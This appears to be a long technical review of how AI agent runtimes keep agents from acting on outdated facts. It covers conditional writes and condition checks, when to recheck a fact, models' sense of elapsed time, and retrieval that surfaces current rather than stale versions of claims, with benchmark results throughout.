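ShiftGuard, the test system of Zheng and colleagues, compares these approaches on sixteen operations that agents perform on computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting an approved role. It pairs each harmful change with a benign one, as with the failed validation and the audit note that both advanced a snapshot's version number. Some tests also include an irrelevant change, such as a note in a separate log, which leaves the record's version number unchanged.

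The researchers tried three main checks, all run inside the write itself. The global check blocked the action if the system's overall change counter had moved. The version check blocked it if the record had changed since the runtime read it. The condition check tested the facts that justify the action. For a snapshot, it tested whether the snapshot had passed validation, nobody had promoted it yet, policy allowed the promotion, and the data was intact.

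On a PostgreSQL database, each check faced 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 benign or irrelevant ones, and 320 trials with no change.

| Check | Harmful changes let through | Benign or irrelevant changes blocked | Trials with a correct final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version, as recorded by the runtime | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

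The last column includes trials in which another program had already produced the right result. The version check blocked every benign change to the record itself and no change elsewhere. Its 80 per cent figure therefore depends on the test design, in which 80 per cent of the benign changes were to the record.

In a second experiment, other programs changed records at random times. With sixteen such programs and a 0.3-second pause for the agent to think, the version check needlessly stopped 4.8 per cent of attempts when a tenth of the other programs' changes were harmless, and 45.5 per cent when seven-tenths were. In the latter case, the agent safely completed 78 per cent of its attempts with the condition check and 34 per cent with the version check. Condition checks are therefore most useful for records that often change in harmless ways.

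### Hazards that nobody listed

Zheng and colleagues then introduced five dangers that their declared conditions didn't cover:

- A new job begins to use a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The approval for a role expires before the agent grants the role.
- Somebody promotes a newer snapshot of the same data.
- Another worker starts to replace the compromised password or key that the agent is replacing.
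- The pool of spare computing capacity runs out before the agent expands a job.

The condition check let all five through in every trial. The version check stopped the three that changed the agent's target record, but it missed the new use of the file and the exhausted capacity because the database stored those in other tables. A condition check protects only against what its developer thought of, so it can miss changes to the record that a version check would catch.

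A runtime can combine the two by testing the conditions and also holding the action if anything else in the record has changed, except for fields that a developer has marked as harmless. This would allow the action when the only change is an audit note, and still catch the three hazards that the version check caught. Similarly, ATR replans or blocks by default if an input changes and no precise test covers it.

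The researchers also removed some of the declared conditions to see what would go wrong. Without the policy condition, every harmful policy change went undetected. Without the condition on the record's status, such as whether a job had failed, 81 per cent of actions based on an outdated status went ahead. Removing the data-integrity condition made no difference, because the test for duplicate actions caught the same cases. Overlapping conditions like these give some protection when one is omitted. ATR's test with deleted links excluded that protection by design.

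### Where the version number comes from

A version check can also miss a change if the model, rather than the runtime, supplies the version number. Suppose the agent reads a snapshot at version 17, but the model mistakenly writes 18 in its proposal. A failed validation then moves the record to version 18. The database compares 18 with 18, finds no difference and promotes the bad snapshot. If the runtime had supplied the 17 it recorded, the database would have rejected the write.

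The 4.9 per cent rate of unsafe writes reported earlier for the model's own numbers is an average over three small open models: Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B. Phi-4-mini caused all the unsafe writes in that batch. In 44 per cent of its proposals, it gave a different version from the one it had seen, which led to unsafe writes in 14.7 per cent of its decisions. Llama-3.2-3B, tested separately, had an unsafe write rate of 14.8 per cent in one batch and 31.7 per cent in another.

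Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, had rates of 1.1 and 0.1 per cent. Frontier models may do better still, but the runtime already has the right number, so there is no reason to depend on the model to copy it.

### A separate check just before the write

Some tools don't accept conditional writes, so the runtime can only check the current state and then send an ordinary write. The 45.5 per cent rate of unsafe writes reported earlier for this method equals the share of ShiftGuard trials that included a harmful change, because the researchers timed every such change to happen between the check and the write.

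When changes came at random times instead, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts, even under loads where unchecked writes went wrong up to 66 per cent of the time. The check and write together usually took less than half a millisecond, so few changes fell between them. An agent that deals with a supplier's website would have a longer gap between check and write, because each request has to cross the internet.

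A last-moment check is therefore worthwhile for catching ordinary changes, though it may miss some. It's much weaker against an attacker who can time the change. The 45.5 per cent and 0.2 per cent figures measure different things, and neither estimates how often a company's agents would go wrong.

### Conditions that depend on another system

A conditional write on an order record misses a change to a refund policy stored elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues tested this by having ATR confirm that a refund was valid, changing the policy so that it no longer was, and then attempting the payment. When the write checked only the order's version, the invalid refund went through in all 100 runs. When the write also had to match the policy's version, the target rejected it in all 100 runs. Every run repeated the same scripted sequence, so the test demonstrates the flaw and the fix but doesn't measure how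 often the problem occurs.

A condition can be hard to protect even when all the facts are in one database. Zheng and colleagues returned to the agent that deletes an unused file and added a check for references from other jobs to the delete command. The check worked if another program had already saved its reference. If the program was still saving it, the delete command could read the database as it was before the reference existed. In all 100 such trials, the agent deleted a file that was in use.

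The researchers fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record first. The deleting program then waited for the other program to finish, looked for references and found the new one. It made no errors in 100 trials, and the median time for a deletion rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. But a program that adds references without taking the lock can still cause the error.

Shared budgets create the same difficulty on a larger scale, as with the two purchases in the previous section that together exceeded a department's budget. Companies often keep budget rules in a policy engine, a separate program that returns "allow" or "deny" before an action. They can then change a rule without rewriting the tools, but the decision can go out of date before the tool acts. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) reports a test of the policy engine Cedar with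 256 competing transfers and a budget for 50, in which about 81 went through. Cedar applied the rule correctly to the total it received, but that total could change before the transfer. The paper's own system, MasuGate, also keeps rules in a separate policy, but it allowed exactly 50 transfers because it protects the budget from the check until the transfer commits.

In a scripted purchasing test, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit enforced its built-in daily cost limit for each agent in every run. But about 13 of the 72 purchases it completed per run relied on an outdated team budget or stock level, because those facts were outside the component that enforced the limit. MasuGate completed about 71 purchases per run, all valid. The test used no language models, and its results reflect how the researchers connected each product to the database.

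MasuGate's guarantee also requires the system that holds a fact to help protect it. He and Yu, in *When AI Agents Commit*, give four ways to protect an outside fact until an action commits:

- **Shared transaction.** The company keeps the fact in the same database as the action and checks both in one transaction.
- **Reservation.** The fact's owner promises to keep it unchanged for this particular action until the action commits or definitely fails.
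- **Joint commit.** The outside system takes part in a procedure in which all the systems commit or none does. It must also keep other transactions from interfering.
- **Guaranteed period.** The owner guarantees the fact for a fixed time. This works only if the systems' clocks agree closely enough and the commit has a proven maximum duration.

An ordinary expiry date isn't enough, because the certifier can suspend a certificate before it expires. For the valve's price, a binding quotation works as a reservation. The certifier's public register probably offers none of the four, so the factory's only option is to check it immediately before payment and accept a small remaining risk.

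### Must every input stay the same?

He and Yu define two standards for deciding whether an action may go ahead. The stricter one, cognitive serializability, requires that every input the agent used still matches what the agent read, and that the policy is also unchanged. These conditions must all hold at a single moment, and the runtime must protect them until the action commits. If an input is a certificate, the runtime must also confirm that the issuer still treats it as current, because the issuer may have replaced it with a newer one even if the file is unchanged.

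Under the weaker standard, effect-compatible cognitive admission, inputs may change as long as the exact action is valid under all the current inputs and the current policy together. Suppose the manager approves an order for the valve at the supplier's current price, up to €500 excluding tax. If the price rises from €480 to €499, the strict standard stops the order and the weaker one allows it.

The best argument for the strict standard is that nobody has to know in advance which inputs mattered. The agent may have chosen this supplier because a rival charged €495 for the same valve. If this supplier now charges €499, the order is still within the limit, but the reason for choosing it is gone. A condition that tests only the limit would miss this. Lyu and colleagues note that ATR can confirm that an action's stated premises still hold, but not that the action was the best choice.

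However, the strict standard can often stop agents because they read many facts. If an agent reads 50 facts and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of changing during the wait, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Starting again takes time, during which something else may change. The standard also requires a complete record of what the agent read, including its memories and any instructions, and the guarantee no longer holds if an entry is missing.

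He and Yu compared the standards in a simulated purchasing system. When outside evidence or policies changed in 20 per cent of transactions, 80.1 per cent of all transactions committed under the strict standard and 92.8 per cent under the weaker one. This difference means that about 64 per cent of the affected transactions were still valid under the benchmark's rules. Without such changes, the system completed at most 1,418 transactions a second under the strict standard and 1,842 under the weaker one. The researchers simulated the agents' reasoning as a delay. They also chose which changes to introduce, so the share of benign changes could be very different in real workloads.

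Under the weaker standard, the current inputs have to be tested together, because changes that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination. Suppose a company has 20 units on order and a cap of 100, and an agent plans to order 60 more. If only the existing orders change, from 20 to 35, the new total of 95 is within the cap. If only the cap changes, from 100 to 80, the total of 80 just meets it. If both change, the total of 95 exceeds the cap of 80.

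The paper uses almost the same example but has the existing orders rise to 45, which would break even the original cap. More seriously, its results list the case with 45 existing units and a cap of 80 as correctly admitted because 60 plus 45 is supposedly no more than 80, when the total is 105. Either the paper misstates the test or the prototype accepted an invalid order, which undermines the claim that the prototype accepted none.

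For most purchases, the weaker standard is more practical if the company can state its premises clearly. The strict standard makes more sense when an action is hard to reverse and depends on a judgement that nobody can reduce to a few conditions. A runtime can also combine the two, for example by requiring the bank account to match exactly while allowing the price to change within a limit.

### Who writes the conditions?

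In the ATR and ShiftGuard experiments, developers wrote the conditions by hand. A company with hundreds of tools may want a language model to write them, but the evidence on that is mixed. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn customer-service policies into rules that software could enforce. They found structural defects in 37 per cent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 per cent of those for a shop. For example, an instruction to authenticate users before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed.

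Yu and colleagues caught such defects with ordinary software that compared each rule with the tools' descriptions. Other rules were structurally sound but blocked legitimate work. The researchers looked for these by replaying the rules on transcripts of earlier successful tasks. One rule from their development tests would have blocked 96 per cent of the calls it governed in those tasks. A company could test its own conditions in the same way before enforcing them.

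Models did much better in *Contract2Tool* (2026), which asked them to infer what a tool needs before an agent can use it. They identified these requirements almost perfectly from the tool's input format or documentation. But the experiment used 100 invented tools and a fixed list of possible requirements, such as having a calendar event's identifier. A refund tool's input format may show that it needs an amount, but it won't necessarily show that the agent can refund at most £100.

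*StateMirror* (2026) extracts conditions from the coding agent's proposed action instead. For instance, if a command opens a file or uses a software package, the runtime can check that the file or package exists. On 2,508 actions, 94 per cent of its warnings were correct, and its overall score implies that it caught about 72 per cent of the invalid actions. These checks show whether a command can run, not whether it's still justified. In Rapoport's experiment at Backslash, for example, the script that wiped the production database existed and ran as written.

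The model could also judge each change, as in the CoAgent system of Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, where the model misjudged a change in 5 of 100 trials. A model might notice that the rival supplier is now cheaper even if nobody wrote a condition about it. The safest rule would let the model stop an action that passes the written conditions, but not approve one that fails them.

### What the agent does after a refusal

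An agent whose action is refused may try again. This is often the right response to a version conflict in ordinary software, where a program rereads the record and repeats its change with the new version number. But retrying is dangerous if the record changed in a way that makes the action harmful. For example, if a snapshot fails validation and its record moves to version 18, a retry with version number 18 would pass a version check.

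Zheng and colleagues tested how four small open models responded to 1,839 refusals after harmful changes, varying only the information the runtime gave the model. Repeating the action was unsafe in every case.

| Information in the refusal | Unsafe attempts to repeat the action |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a copy of the record that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
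| A required condition has failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The particular condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the current record and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the condition reduced repeat attempts by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. The models varied widely. Llama-3.2-3B tried again after 96.5 per cent of the least informative refusals, compared with 26.9 per cent for Qwen3-4B. More informative refusals reduce repeat attempts, but the runtime still has to block the action each time.

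If the agent needs a new plan, it may not have to start over. *REVISE* (2026) describes a runtime that records what each step read and which earlier steps it depended on. Before accepting a step's result, the runtime checks it against every change since the step began. It holds back the effects of tool calls until this check passes, and rejects the step if there is a conflict or the record of its inputs is incomplete. The agent then repeats only the affected work. For example, if the certifier suspends the valve's certificate, the agent has to look for another valve. If it finds one from the same supplier, it can keep its work on the bank account, provided the account number is still current.

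## When should an agent check a fact again?

When an agent should check a fact again depends on how often the fact changes, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time and money a check takes. Rereading every source before every step is slow and expensive, but an agent that reads each source only once relies on facts that may be hours or days old.

### A simple model of ageing facts

Suppose a fact changes at random, at a constant average rate λ. The chance that it has changed at least once by age t is

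1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. If the valve's price changes once a day on average, a two-hour-old reading has a 1 − e^(−2/24), or 8.0 per cent, chance of being out of date. After a full day the chance is 63 per cent rather than 100, because some days bring several changes and others bring none.

A check is worth making when the expected loss from skipping it exceeds its cost:

loss × (1 − e^(−λt)) > cost of a check

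Suppose ordering at a stale price costs the factory €40 in corrections and delays, and checking the price costs €0.02. A check is then worth its cost once the chance that the price has changed exceeds 0.02/40, or 0.05 per cent. For a price that changes once a day, that happens about 43 seconds after the last check.

At such low probabilities, the break-even age is roughly the average time between changes multiplied by the cost of a check and divided by the loss. If a check costs €0.02, the break-even age is as follows.

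| Average time between changes | Loss of €4 | Loss of €40 | Loss of €4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 7 minutes | 43 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 days | 3.6 hours | 22 minutes | 13 seconds |
| One year | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 2.6 minutes |

Only harmful changes should count towards the rate. If two-thirds of the supplier's price changes stay within the margin the manager approved, the break-even age for the €40 loss triples to about 130 seconds.

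Nobody knows these rates exactly, but precision hardly matters when the wait is long. The valve payment goes out two hours after the agent reads the price. With the same costs, checking the price again would be worthwhile even if it changed only once every five months.

### The same fact, a different action

The loss from acting on an outdated fact depends on the action, so an agent can't decide whether to check a fact again from its age alone. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

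They also prove that a larger loss doesn't always call for a check, because checks can be wrong and giving up an action has a cost too. Suppose the valve's price has an 8 per cent chance of being stale, a check gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and dropping the order costs the factory €5. Their formulas then give three ranges:

- If a wrong order would cost less than about €8.30, the agent should go ahead without checking, since dropping the order costs nearly as much as the mistake.
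- Between €8.30 and about €1,090, it should check.
- Above €1,090, it should drop the order without checking. Even after a reassuring result, a 0.46 per cent chance of a stale price remains, and at that size of loss the risk costs more than the €5.

In practice, the factory would first look for a more reliable check, such as a phone call to the supplier.

The researchers built these ideas into AMV-Guard, a gate between the model and its tools. It works out which stored facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change the decision. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulation of messaging, phone settings and similar tools, on cases with many outdated facts. An agent that never checked took a harmful action in 67 per cent of these cases. AMV-Guard and a fixed checking policy with the same information both prevented every harmful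 action, but AMV-Guard spent 33.9 per cent less on checks.

A simplified version did less well in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. It cut checking costs by 21 per cent, but 7.9 per cent of cases still ended in a harmful action, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks than under the fixed policy. AMV-Guard also needs someone to estimate the size of each kind of loss, and the tests counted only the harms that the simulations could detect.

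### Schedules, bursts and slow checks

The assumption of random change has some support. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000) downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the random-change model. But daily downloads couldn't show whether a page had changed more than once in a day, and they acknowledged that some pages might change on a regular schedule.

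The chance that a fact has changed also depends on the time of day. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance*, a paper on web crawlers, cites a study by Brewington and Cybenko which found that most web pages change during US working hours, from 5am to 5pm Californian time on weekdays, or 60 of the 168 hours in a week. If a price that changes once a day on average changed only in those hours, a two-hour-old reading would have a 21 per cent chance of being stale during working hours and no chance at night, compared with the model's 8 per cent at all times.

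The model does not work for facts that change on a fixed timetable. If a supplier updates its prices at midnight, a price read at 09:00 is still correct at 23:00, but one read at 23:59 is out of date two minutes later. A runtime that has the timetable should check again after each scheduled update, however old the reading is.

Changes can also come in bursts. Thirty price changes a month average one a day, but if all thirty happen during a one-day sale, the model overstates the risk on the other days and badly understates it during the sale. A runtime can partly correct for this by checking more often after it detects a change.

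The model also assumes that a check returns the current value at once. Many websites serve saved copies of their pages, so a new reading may already be an hour old. In that case, a check is worthwhile only when the agent's existing reading is at least 43 seconds older than the copy it would get. A check could even replace a twenty-minute-old price with an hour-old one. The runtime should therefore date a reading by when the value was current at the source, if the source provides that time, rather than by when the response arrived.

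### When an action depends on several facts

If ten independent facts are each 98 per cent likely to be current, the chance that all ten are current is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. For that chance to be 98 per cent, each fact must be 99.8 per cent likely to be current. A price that changes once a day on average is 98 per cent likely to be current 29 minutes after the agent reads it, and 99.8 per cent likely after about three minutes.

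When facts change together, there is less risk that at least one is out of date than when they change independently. Suppose ten prices each have a 98 per cent chance of being current. If they all come from a single list that the supplier always replaces as a whole, the chance that all ten are current is also 98 per cent, and the agent can check them all by checking the list's version token once.

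Checking many facts also takes time, and the first results get older while the remaining checks run. If ten checks run one after another and take two seconds each, the first result is 18 seconds old when the last one arrives. The runtime can run the checks at the same time or check the fastest-changing facts last.

### Keeping a copy fresh

Companies often keep a local copy of prices or stock levels, refresh it on a schedule, and let their agents read the copy. The copy is correct just after a refresh, and the chance that a given item is still current then falls as e^(−λt) until the next one. Cho and Garcia-Molina averaged this over the interval I between refreshes to get the copy's average freshness:

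(1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

If items change once a day on average, a daily refresh keeps an average of 63 per cent of the copies current. Refreshing about twice a day raises this to 80 per cent, and refreshing every hour to 98 per cent. These figures apply to an agent that reads the copy at a random moment. Just before a daily refresh, only 37 per cent of the copies are still current.

Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that refreshing every item equally often always gives a higher average freshness than refreshing items in proportion to how often they change. In one of their examples, five items change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the system can make five refreshes a day. The best plan refreshes each of the first four items between 1.1 and 1.4 times a day and never refreshes the fifth, because a new copy of it would go out of date so quickly that the refresh does more good elsewhere.

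That plan maximizes the average over all items, treating each as equally important. But an agent about to pay needs one particular price to be right, however often it changes. An agent gains little by keeping copies of facts that change very fast, so it should read them from the source when it needs them.

### Expiry times, change notices and final checks

An expiry time limits how old a reading can get. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested this on a simulated company whose licences, staff, prices and contracts changed from day to day. The agent's local copy refreshed licence assignments every day, prices every seven days and contract terms every thirty. Twenty-eight days after the copy was first built, 4 of the agent's answers to 180 questions were out of date, compared with 45 when the scheduled refreshes were switched off. The test used synthetic data and a single model,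 but the refreshes clearly caused the difference, because both settings gave the same number of out-of-date answers to the same questions when the copy was one day old.

An agent that relies on expiry times won't detect a change that happens before a record expires. The valve's price record was valid from 09:00 until noon, so it still counted as valid after the price rose at 10:10. If a price changes once a day on average, a three-hour expiry leaves up to a 12 per cent chance that the recorded price is out of date.

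A change notice can reach the runtime much sooner. The supplier's system might send a message whenever a price changes, or the runtime might monitor a news feed. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity operator announces emergency works at a substation that will cut power to the restaurant's district. Only news published after 13:05 could show that the choice had become wrong, however fresh the evidence was at the time.

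The notice names only the substation, so a search for the restaurant's name would miss it. The researchers therefore had a model list three to eight events that would spoil the plan each time it made a decision. Search software then compared each new announcement with these watch conditions. They tested this on 128 invented decisions, half of which needed to change.

Matching announcements against the text of the decision found 62 per cent of the important ones. Adding all the background information found every important announcement but delivered 89 misleading items. The watch conditions found 92 per cent and delivered 20 misleading items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made the right final choice in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent when it received no announcements.

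Notices can get lost or arrive late, and many sources don't send any. A runtime shouldn't treat silence as confirmation, because the connection may have failed. A check at the commit point doesn't depend on notices, but it may come too late to arrange an alternative. For example, every other restaurant nearby may be full at 20:30.

| Method | When the runtime learns of a change | Main weakness | Where it works best |
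|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | At the first refresh after the reading expires | Misses changes before the expiry | Research and early planning |
| Change notice | Soon after the source announces it | Notices may fail or not exist | Long waits, when an alternative takes time to arrange |
| Check at the commit point | Just before the action | May leave no time for a new plan | Payments and other actions that are hard to undo |

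An important purchase can use all three. There is still a short gap between the final check and the purchase. Few random changes got through this gap in the ShiftGuard tests, and a lease or conditional write can close it if the source supports one.

### How often to reconsider the plan

Checking a price takes much less work than rethinking a whole purchase. Long before language models existed, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied the time agents lose to rethinking in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They ran simple software agents in a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and agents score points by filling them before they vanish. Bold agents carried out their whole plan before thinking again, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity and had less time to act as a result.

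The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. But the cautious agents gave up on holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones, so they did better when the world changed quickly. This fits the simple model, where the break-even age shrinks as changes become more frequent.

An agent built on a language model can act boldly while its plan's premises hold and cautiously when they don't. The runtime can test the premises as often as the break-even age suggests, which takes little compute, and have the model reconsider the plan only when one of them fails. Because written premises don't cover every change, a long task may still need an occasional full review.

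### Can a model tell when a fact is too old?

A developer could instead leave the timing to the model, which has read the conversation and may understand that share prices change faster than baggage rules. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests this with TicToc, a dataset covering 76 scenarios, from stock markets and intensive-care monitors to patents and company policies. In each conversation, an agent looks something up, time passes, and the user asks a question that depends on the earlier result. The researchers varied only the length of the gap. The gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes or three hours in fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days or three months in slow-changing ones.

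At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept only the cases where the judges clearly agreed. They scored 18 models by averaging two rates: how often a model looked again when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. Guessing or always looking again would score 50 per cent.

Without timestamps, nothing in the conversation showed how much time had passed, so most models scored close to 50 per cent and the best scored just over 55. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 per cent. Most models simply made more tool calls, including calls that people considered unnecessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if the number of messages were a measure of time. Adding a note of the elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed", improved a few scores by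 one to four percentage points and left most unchanged.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Fine-tuning on people's preferences worked much better. All five small open models trained this way improved greatly on scenarios they hadn't seen in training. The largest had eight billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much training would help larger models.

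TicToc measures agreement with people, who may misjudge how fast something changes, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. In one of its invented conversations, a user books a health check for 6 May and saves notes about fasting before it. On 5 June the user returns and asks the agent, which can call a clock, how to spend the evening.

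Four of the five models almost always called the clock, but in 42 of 92 replies after a clock call, the agent treated the past appointment as still to come. Across three versions of the test, 116 of 346 replies told the user to prepare for the appointment even though the model had written in its reasoning that the date was past. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made no such errors, while the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash made them in two-thirds of its replies, so newer models may be getting better at this.

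The researchers then put the current date in the request, which reduced mistaken replies from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. When the runtime compared the dates itself and notified the model that the appointment had passed, mistaken replies fell from 73 to 0 in 123 cases.

This looks at odds with TicToc, where supplying the elapsed time barely helped. The difference is probably in how much the model had to judge. If it is told "two minutes passed", it must still decide whether that is too long for this fact, a decision it doesn't face when told "the appointment date has passed". A runtime can likewise tell the model that a price reading has expired instead of giving the reading's age. The runtime should state only what its records support, though. When the model was told that the date had passed, more than half of its replies used wording associated with a completed appointment, although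 no record showed whether the user had attended.

### Who should decide?

The runtime should decide when a check is required. It already stores the time of each reading and can compare that time with a limit, whereas models don't reliably act on such comparisons. Merimi and colleagues found a similar benefit from leaving dates to software. In one of their tests, a rule that discarded news about disruptions starting after the planned activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85 to 92 per cent. It made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which were already right at least 97 per cent of the time.

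Software can also enforce a check that the model might skip. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which blocks a tool call until the required earlier steps have succeeded. For example, a customer-service agent can't open an order until it has confirmed that the order belongs to the customer. In simulated shop and airline work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 77.4 per cent of the time with only written instructions, and GPT-5 followed them 83.7 per cent of the time. With Agent-C, both followed them 100 per cent of the time and completed slightly more tasks.

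If a fact can change, the rule for checking it needs to set a maximum age as well as an order. "Check the price before paying" would let an agent pay at 11:05 based on a price it read at 09:00. The rule could instead be "check the price no more than 43 seconds before paying".

The model can still trigger extra checks. These may be needed when something no rule covers casts doubt on a fact, such as an email from the supplier announcing new prices, and an unnecessary check costs only two cents. The model shouldn't be able to skip a compulsory check. If the supplier's page or the certifier's register doesn't respond at 11:05, the runtime should hold the payment and notify the manager which fact it couldn't confirm.

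## How can retrieval and memory return the current version of a claim?

Checking a fact again helps only if the check returns the current version. The purchasing agent gets one entry when it looks up a certificate number in the certifier's register, but it may find several versions of the same claim when it searches its own memory, a document collection or the web, and the search software often ranks an outdated one first.

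### Why similarity search can't prefer the newer version

Many agent memories store short statements and search them by similarity. An embedding model turns each statement and the question into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the statements whose lists are closest to the question's. BM25, an older method, compares words instead and gives more weight to rare ones.

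Suppose the memory contains "the pressure valve's certificate is valid", stored at 09:00, and "the pressure valve's certificate is suspended", stored at 11:05. The question "What is the status of the pressure valve's certificate?" matches both about equally well, because it names the valve and the certificate but not the answer. Adding "now" to the question doesn't help, because neither statement contains a date. The software usually stores the time separately from the text, and similarity search ignores it.

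### Where old versions survive

An outdated claim can reach the agent from any of four places.

| Place | Why the old version is still there | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The owner hasn't updated it | Go to the authority behind the claim, such as the certifier's register |
| Search index | The search service hasn't reread the page since it changed | Open the page itself |
| Page cache | The tool returns a saved copy of the page | Request a live copy, if the tool allows it |
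| Agent's memory | The agent stored the claim and hasn't checked it since | Reread the source |

These delays add up. If a search service rereads a page once a day and the agent keeps the result for twelve hours, the claim can be 36 hours old when the agent uses it.

Commercial web tools differ in whether they return live or stored pages by default. OpenAI's *web search* is live by default, according to its guide, and also has a cached mode that searches only saved content. AWS's *web search* uses an index and a stored snapshot of pages by default, and doesn't contact the live web when the agent sends a query. Anthropic's *web fetch tool* caches the pages it fetches, so the content may not be the latest version, according to its documentation.

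*The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, an undated post on the blog of the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes Claude giving the wrong size limit for a feature of the messaging service Slack. Claude put the limit at 101 rows and 10,000 characters, but Slack's documentation gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, as did ChatGPT. Claude had apparently opened the correct page, but it repeated the wrong answer every time the writer changed the model and asked it to look again. The writer thinks the cache was the most likely cause, which would explain why asking again made no difference. The runtime should therefore request a live page for any check that an action depends on.

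### Ranking the current version first isn't enough

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often similarity search prefers an old version of a claim. The benchmark contains 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a country's head of government, with dates from the public database Wikidata. Each memory system received statements of these facts in order and then answered questions such as "Which team does this person currently play for?" Murshed used 424 facts to tune the systems and the other 468 to test them.

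Plain similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53.0 per cent of the questions, and BM25 for 59.2 per cent. A simple fix, putting the newer of the two most similar statements first, raised the share of correct first results from 46.4 to 92.5 per cent. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, only 53.3 per cent of first results were correct with this fix, because the two most similar statements may both be outdated.

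Sorting also leaves the old statements among the results, and an agent usually passes several results to the language model that writes the answer. Murshed gave two models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, the top five results without any dates.

| Memory system | Current version ranked first | Old and current versions both in top five | Qwen2.5 answers correct | GLM-4.6 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
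| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Similarity search, then sorting by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| Lookup by name, keeping every version | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Lookup by name, keeping only the latest version | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% |

Date sorting doubled the share of correct first results but made Qwen2.5's answers worse. The systems in the bottom two rows both find the subject named in the question and sort the statements about it by date. They returned the same first statement for all 468 questions, so a developer who tested only the first result would have rated them as equal. They differed only in the other four results. With old versions among those four, Qwen2.5's accuracy was 65.6 percentage points lower, and GLM-4.6's was 29.5 points lower.

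Showing the year next to each statement almost eliminated the problem. Qwen2.5 then scored 98.3 per cent with or without the old versions, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7 per cent with them and 97.2 per cent without them. Dates add almost no overhead, so a runtime that has reliable ones should always show them.

Numbering statements by recency may not be enough for every model to use the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones. Qwen2.5 7B answered all 74 questions correctly when the four were the current fact and three unrelated statements. When the outdated version of the fact replaced one unrelated statement, its accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent, and Qwen3 14B's fell from 100 to 87.8 per cent. Every new error repeated the outdated value.

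Their "updates" were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. For example, the older statement correctly attributed *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais, and the newer one attributed it to Thomas Kyd. The models may have chosen the older value because they had learned it in training. If so, the result overstates the effect for facts they hadn't learned, such as a supplier's price. The models were also small. Even so, the result is another reason to leave outdated versions out of the prompt unless the task needs them.

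### Recognizing that two statements concern one fact

Software can remove an old version only if it recognizes that a new statement is about the same fact. This is easy when every statement uses the same full name, as in the tests above. But people usually write a full name once and then shorten it, so Murshed repeated the test with later statements that said "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard". The table gives the share of questions for which the current version came first.

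| How the system recognizes the subject | Full names throughout | Short names in later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above a set threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Similar spelling, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| List of all short names | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| List of all short names, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |

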